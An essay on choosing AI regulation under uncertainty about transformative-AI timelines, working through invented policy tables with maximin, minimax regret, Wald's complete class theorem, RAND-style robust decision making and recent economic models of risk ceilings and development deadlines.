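A government waiting for other countries to sign a treaty still has to decide what to do at home, and it may want to do so without saying how likely transformative AI is to arrive soon. Two old decision rules seem to allow this, because they use only the value of each outcome. The table below gives invented values for three policies on a short and a long timeline.

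| Policy | Short timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules now | 80 | 20 |
| Wait | 0 | 70 |
| Rules with a trigger | 55 | 60 |

Strict rules prevent most of the harm if AI arrives soon but hold back useful work for decades if it doesn't. Waiting lets that work continue but fails to prevent most of the harm if AI arrives soon. Under the third policy, legislators pass the rules now, but the rules take effect only when AI reaches a stated capability. The rules would then start somewhat late if AI arrives soon, and preparing for them would use a few resources if it doesn't.

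### Two rules that use no probabilities

The first rule, maximin, comes from the statistician Abraham Wald and chooses the policy with the best worst case. The second, minimax regret, comes from another statistician, Leonard Savage, and chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

| Policy | Worst value | Regret if short | Regret if long | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules now | 20 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
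| Wait | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Rules with a trigger | 55 | 25 | 10 | 25 |

Both rules choose the trigger. A planner who uses probabilities would instead compare expected values. If *p* is the probability of the short timeline, the expected values are 20 + 60*p* for strict rules, 70 − 70*p* for waiting and 60 − 5*p* for the trigger. The trigger is better than waiting when *p* is above 10/65, or about 15%, and better than strict rules when *p* is below 40/65, or about 62%.

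Anyone whose estimate falls in that range can support the trigger. If "short" means before 2029, the range includes Erdil's estimate of about 20% and Kokotajlo's of more than 50%, as long as Kokotajlo's is not above 62%. They could agree on the policy while still disagreeing about the date, which is what advocates of robust policies hope for.

### When the trigger fires late

The table assumes that the trigger works. Suppose instead that on the short timeline testers notice the capability too late 60% of the time, and that late rules are worth nothing. The trigger's value on that timeline falls to 0.4 × 55, or 22, and its expected value becomes 60 − 38*p*. The trigger is then the best choice only if *p* is between about 31% and 41%. Erdil would wait and Kokotajlo would want strict rules, so neither would support the compromise.

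Maximin and minimax regret also disagree. Maximin still selects the trigger because its worst value, 22, is still above the 20 of strict rules. Minimax regret no longer selects it because its largest regret is now 58, compared with 50 for strict rules. The next table shows how the choice changes as the trigger becomes less reliable.

| Late on the short timeline | Trigger's value there | Range of *p* in which the trigger is best | Maximin | Minimax regret |
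|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55 | 15–62% | Trigger | Trigger |
| 20% of the time | 44 | 19–53% | Trigger | Trigger |
| 40% | 33 | 23–46% | Trigger | Trigger |
| 60% | 22 | 31–41% | Trigger | Strict rules |
| 75% | 14 | None | Strict rules | Strict rules |

At 60%, maximin selects the trigger because its worst case is two points better, even though strict rules would do 58 points better on the short timeline and the trigger would do only 40 points better on the long one. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics, describes maximin as often too conservative for this kind of reason.

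The figure of 22 also depends on a probability, the 60%. A planner who refuses to use probabilities for the timeline has no obvious reason to use one for the tests. Without it, the short timeline splits into two futures, one in which the trigger fires in time and is worth 55, and one in which it fires late and is worth 0. The trigger's worst value is then 0 and its largest regret is 80, so a planner using either decision rule would choose strict rules, even if the chance of the trigger firing late were only one in a thousand.

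Analysts often mix the two approaches. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies minimax regret to climate policy across a set of possible model structures, but averages over the uncertain parameters within each structure. This compromise is sensible because scientists know more about some uncertainties than others, but someone still has to choose which uncertainties get probabilities.

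### A fourth option

In the earlier case, where the trigger is late 60% of the time, a minister might propose subsidies for AI development with no new regulation. This policy is worth 0 on the short timeline and 90 on the long one. Neither decision rule selects it, because its worst value is 0 and its largest regret is 80. But including it as an option raises the best achievable result on the long timeline from 70 to 90, which adds 20 to every other policy's regret there.

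| Policy | Regret if short | Regret if long | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules now | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Wait | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Rules with a trigger | 58 | 30 | 58 |
| Subsidies | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Minimax regret now switches from strict rules back to the trigger, although neither policy has changed. One can defend the switch because the subsidy proposal shows that strict rules would give up more on a long timeline than anyone had realised. But a lobbyist who favours the trigger could also get it adopted by proposing subsidies they don't want. Maximin and expected value avoid this weakness because adding an option never changes how they rank the others.

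A planner who used expected value might well choose the subsidies, which are best whenever *p* is below about 47%. Above that, strict rules are best. The minimax regret choice has switched to the trigger, which is never the best policy by expected value, whatever the value of *p*.

A lottery between strict rules and subsidies would do better on average than the trigger on both timelines. If the government adopted strict rules with a probability of 35% and subsidies with a probability of 65%, the average result would be 28 on the short timeline and 65.5 on the long one, compared with 22 and 60 for the trigger.

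### Wald's complete class theorem

Decision theorists call an option admissible if no other option dominates it. Wald's complete class theorem relates admissible options to probabilities. Duanmu and Roy (2016) state the simplest case in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*. With finitely many futures and finite losses, every admissible option has the best expected value for some assignment of probabilities to those futures. Conversely, an option with the best expected value is admissible if every future has a probability above zero.

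To see why, we can plot each policy as a point, with its value on the short timeline on the horizontal axis and its value on the long timeline on the vertical axis. Lotteries between policies fill in the area between the points. An admissible policy lies on the upper right edge of the resulting shape, so a straight line can touch the shape at that point without cutting into it. The slope of this line gives the probabilities: if it falls by *s* for each unit across, then *p*/(1 − *p*) = *s*, where *p* is the probability of the short timeline.

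In the first table the trigger is a corner, and the ruler can tilt there until it lies along either edge. The edge to strict rules falls by 40 over 25, a slope of 1.6, which gives 62%. The edge to waiting falls by 10 over 55, which gives 15%. These are the ends of the range calculated above. An unreliable trigger makes the corner flatter and the range narrower. The subsidies push the edge outwards until the trigger is inside the shape and the ruler can't touch it at any angle.

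The theorem therefore holds only if lotteries are allowed. Without them, the trigger is still admissible after the subsidies are added, because no single policy is better on both timelines, but no probability makes it optimal. A planner who allows lotteries may also want to use one. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows that when the evidence does not settle which of two treatments is better, minimax regret can recommend choosing between them at random. With the unreliable trigger and no subsidies, a government could cut its largest regret from 50 to about 30 by adopting strict rules with 49% probability and the trigger otherwise. Randomising is easy in a programme that treats thousands of people, but a parliament would find it hard to defend choosing its AI law by lot.

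*Towards Machine Wald* (2015) sketches the proof as a game against an adversary. In the example, the government picks a policy and an opponent picks the timeline that will hurt it most. If the government may choose its policy by lottery, the opponent does best by also choosing at random, with a probability of about 41% for the short timeline. A government that follows maximin in this form acts exactly as if it believed the short timeline had that probability, and so does one that follows minimax regret.

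With infinitely many futures, the theorem needs further conditions, roughly that the set of futures is closed and bounded and that results change smoothly from one future to the next. Without them, an admissible choice may not be the best choice under any ordinary probability distribution. Duanmu and Roy give a standard example from statistics, a common estimate of the average of a bell-shaped distribution. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) restores the link between admissible choices and probabilities by allowing probabilities smaller than any ordinary positive number. Planners who sort AI futures into a few cases can use the simple version of the theorem.

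### Which futures count, and what is good enough

Many planners use neither Wald's rule nor Savage's. They look for a policy that does acceptably well in many plausible futures. They can implicitly give some futures more weight than others, either when they decide what counts as "acceptably" well or when they decide which futures are "plausible".

With the unreliable trigger, if the minimum acceptable result is 20, strict rules and the trigger both pass on both timelines. If it is 21, only the trigger passes on both. If it is 25, strict rules pass only on the short timeline, and the trigger and waiting pass only on the long one. The planner might break this tie by counting futures. The trigger passes in four futures out of five if an analyst has described one short timeline and four long ones, but strict rules do if the analyst has described four short timelines and one long one. Counting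 gives every future the same probability, so an analyst can change the weights by describing one timeline in more detail.

A future missing from the list has no weight. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of these methods, notes that the usual minimax approach takes the restrictions on what is possible as given before any data come in. In AI policy the restriction is often a single adjective, such as "credible" in Sarma and colleagues' phrase "shortest credible timelines". Someone has to decide which timelines are credible, and it is hard to see how they could do so without some idea of probability.

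Adding a future can affect the choice as much as leaving one out. Suppose the list includes a world in which it is already too late and every policy is worth 0. All policies then have the same worst case, so maximin can no longer choose between them. The new future doesn't change the minimax regret result, because every policy has zero regret there. Few people would want a hopeless scenario to affect which policy they choose for the others. This is a fairly good reason to prefer minimax regret to maximin, even though adding an option can change how minimax regret ranks the existing ones.

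It is also unclear what a unit of regret means. *Producing Policy Recommendations* suggests treating the largest regret as the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay. This works for a training scheme with a budget, but it is harder to apply if one of the futures is a catastrophe that leaves nobody to compensate.

### Is an implied weight a belief?

Defenders of robust methods can accept this mathematics and deny that it undermines their position. The theorem shows that some probabilities would justify a choice, not that the person who made it believes them. Duanmu and Roy define expected loss "irrespective of the interpretation" of the probabilities. A minister with no view about the date may choose the trigger because it would be easy to defend at an inquiry on either timeline.

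The weights also mix probability with importance, and an observer who sees only the choice cannot separate the two. If the minister thinks results on the short timeline matter twice as much as the table shows, the range of 31–41% becomes about 19–26%.

This reply is correct, but the implied weight is still useful. A minister who is confident that the probability is below 10%, and who accepts the values in the table, should notice that waiting has a higher expected value than the unreliable trigger, about 63 compared with 56. The minister may have a good reason to choose the trigger anyway, but should be able to explain it.

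A second reply is that people can agree on a range more easily than on a number. This is true, and it helps more when the range is wide. A committee can probably agree that *p* is somewhere between 15% and 62%. It is much less likely to agree on 31% to 41%, where a modest change in anyone's forecast would change the decision. The case for ignoring the exact probability is therefore strongest when a policy loses little on either timeline, and a policy with an unreliable trigger does not meet that condition.

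### Robust decision making

The third reply is to bring the probabilities into the open at the end of the analysis instead of assuming them at the start. This is the approach of robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that methods of this family can repair the broken conversation between experts, officials and the public, because they use several models and work out solutions together with the people concerned. The procedure has five steps:

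1. The parties list their goals, the policies open to them, the things they cannot know and the models that connect these.
2. Analysts run each policy through the models in hundreds or thousands of futures.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which a policy fails, often with statistical software that finds clusters of failures.
4. They show how likely those conditions would have to be for another policy to become the better choice.
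5. The parties use this to design a better policy, and test it again.

In an early application, Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology. They used a model with 30 uncertain inputs and selected 1,611 futures. All reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000, but their emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. A combination of taxes and subsidies was robust both by minimax regret and by the number of futures in which it did well.

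The small table is enough to try the last three steps by hand. The trigger does badly when the timeline is short and the tests are late. How often would the tests have to be late for another policy to do better?

| Probability of the short timeline | The trigger is best if it is late less than | Otherwise the best choice is |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% of the time | Wait |
| 30% | 58% | Wait |
| 40% | 64% | Strict rules |
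| 50% | 27% | Strict rules |

If officials all put the probability of the short timeline at 30% to 40%, they need only decide whether the tests would be late more than about 58% of the time. They don't have to agree on the date of transformative AI. How often the tests would be late is still a forecast, but trials of the tests could inform it.

They can also improve the policy. Suppose legislators require work on a model to stop briefly whenever its test results are ambiguous. This might cut the share of late triggers from 60% to 20% and lower the policy's value on the long timeline by 5 points, so that the policy is worth 44 and 55. It would then be the best of the original three policies for any probability between 25% and 49%, and the best under both maximin and minimax regret. Improving the forecasts enough to make as much difference to the decision would have taken a lot of work.

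The method cannot remove every hidden weight, because the parties still choose the futures, the models and the standard of success, and they might all overlook the same danger. But it makes those choices visible, and a sceptic can add a future and rerun the analysis. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* concludes that no method for deep uncertainty gives policymakers a unique solution. Lempert's approach isn't meant to give one, so this objection is weaker against it than against a rule that selects a single best option.

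### How far anyone has applied this to AI

RAND lists water planning, energy and coastal resilience, but not AI, as areas where it uses robust decision making. Most work on AI under deep uncertainty is still qualitative. For example, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends regulators who can act early and scale up their response, rules that adapt quickly, and risk thresholds suited to complex systems. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes simulation as one of the most underused tools in the field. Other researchers have sketched models in which companies, governments and users react to one another, but nobody appears to have published a full analysis that tests AI policies in thousands of simulated futures.

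RAND has instead run exercises with people. Girven, who works on them, reports 52 sessions based on nine crisis scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 hours of play. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions in which 119 officials and experts dealt with a simulated pandemic from a virus that AI had helped to create. Such exercises can reveal that nobody knows who should make a decision, but they cover too few futures to show how often a policy would fail.

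Economists have built models to find the policy with the best worst-case outcome. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a company that learns privately whether its technology is harmful, and a regulator that does not know what the company will learn or how fast. The best worst-case policy is a fixed fee at the start, no further tax on research, and a hard limit on how far development may go. Without the limit, a company that has seen no disaster may grow slightly more optimistic and continue, even though a regulator with the same evidence would stop. If the regulator also learns, the limit should change as the regulator's beliefs change.

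That result holds however the company might learn, so the policy is robust to ignorance about learning. But it still depends on an estimate of the danger. The model starts from a probability, shared by both sides, that the technology is beneficial, and the more optimistic the regulator is, the further it wants development to go.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to the pacing proposals of autumn 2026. In the paper, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling. The regulator also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than a year late, so that a foreign rival cannot catch up. Gan counts time from the arrival of an automated coder, so the regulator doesn't need to know the calendar year. The biggest unknown is how much protection a month of safety research provides. The other numbers come largely from the AI Futures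 Project's judgments, not measurements.

In Gan's main scenario, AI takes 18 months at full speed to get from an automated coder to a system that surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks. The deadline allows 12 more, so the company has at most 30 months. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the research has to halve its risk 5.8 times. At Gan's central value for research productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company puts all its computing power into it, so the research takes at least 17.2 months. If it is less than 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as that, no policy can meet both the deadline and the risk ceiling.

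Gan also describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of the central value. The company does only safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. By then computing power has quadrupled, so the same capability research takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At the 69% level this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, against 75% at full speed in the central case. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years. A regulator who can rule out productivity below the central value can choose a milder version, under which customers lose 4.1%.

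The regulator still makes a judgment about probability when it decides which productivities to rule out. Suppose it thinks there is a 2% chance that safety research is only half as productive as the central value. It may be able to promise both this ceiling and this deadline if 2% is small enough to ignore, but not otherwise. Gan's guarantee does not depend on how likely each productivity above the bound is, but it depends completely on where the regulator puts the bound.

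The model's results are less sensitive to the overall level of danger assumed. Gan repeats the analysis with chances of catastrophe at full speed of 25%, 10% and 5%, and the 57% and 69% figures do not change, because the ceiling falls in proportion to the danger. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore use the same two figures, as long as they accept different ceilings.

They would still have to agree that safety research works. If it achieved nothing, rules that reserved computing power for customers and safety would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in this scenario, because they would slow development by a year and so keep dangerous models in use for longer. Gan assumes that companies obey the rules and that someone can measure the monthly risk. Nobody has yet measured how much a month of safety research reduces that risk.
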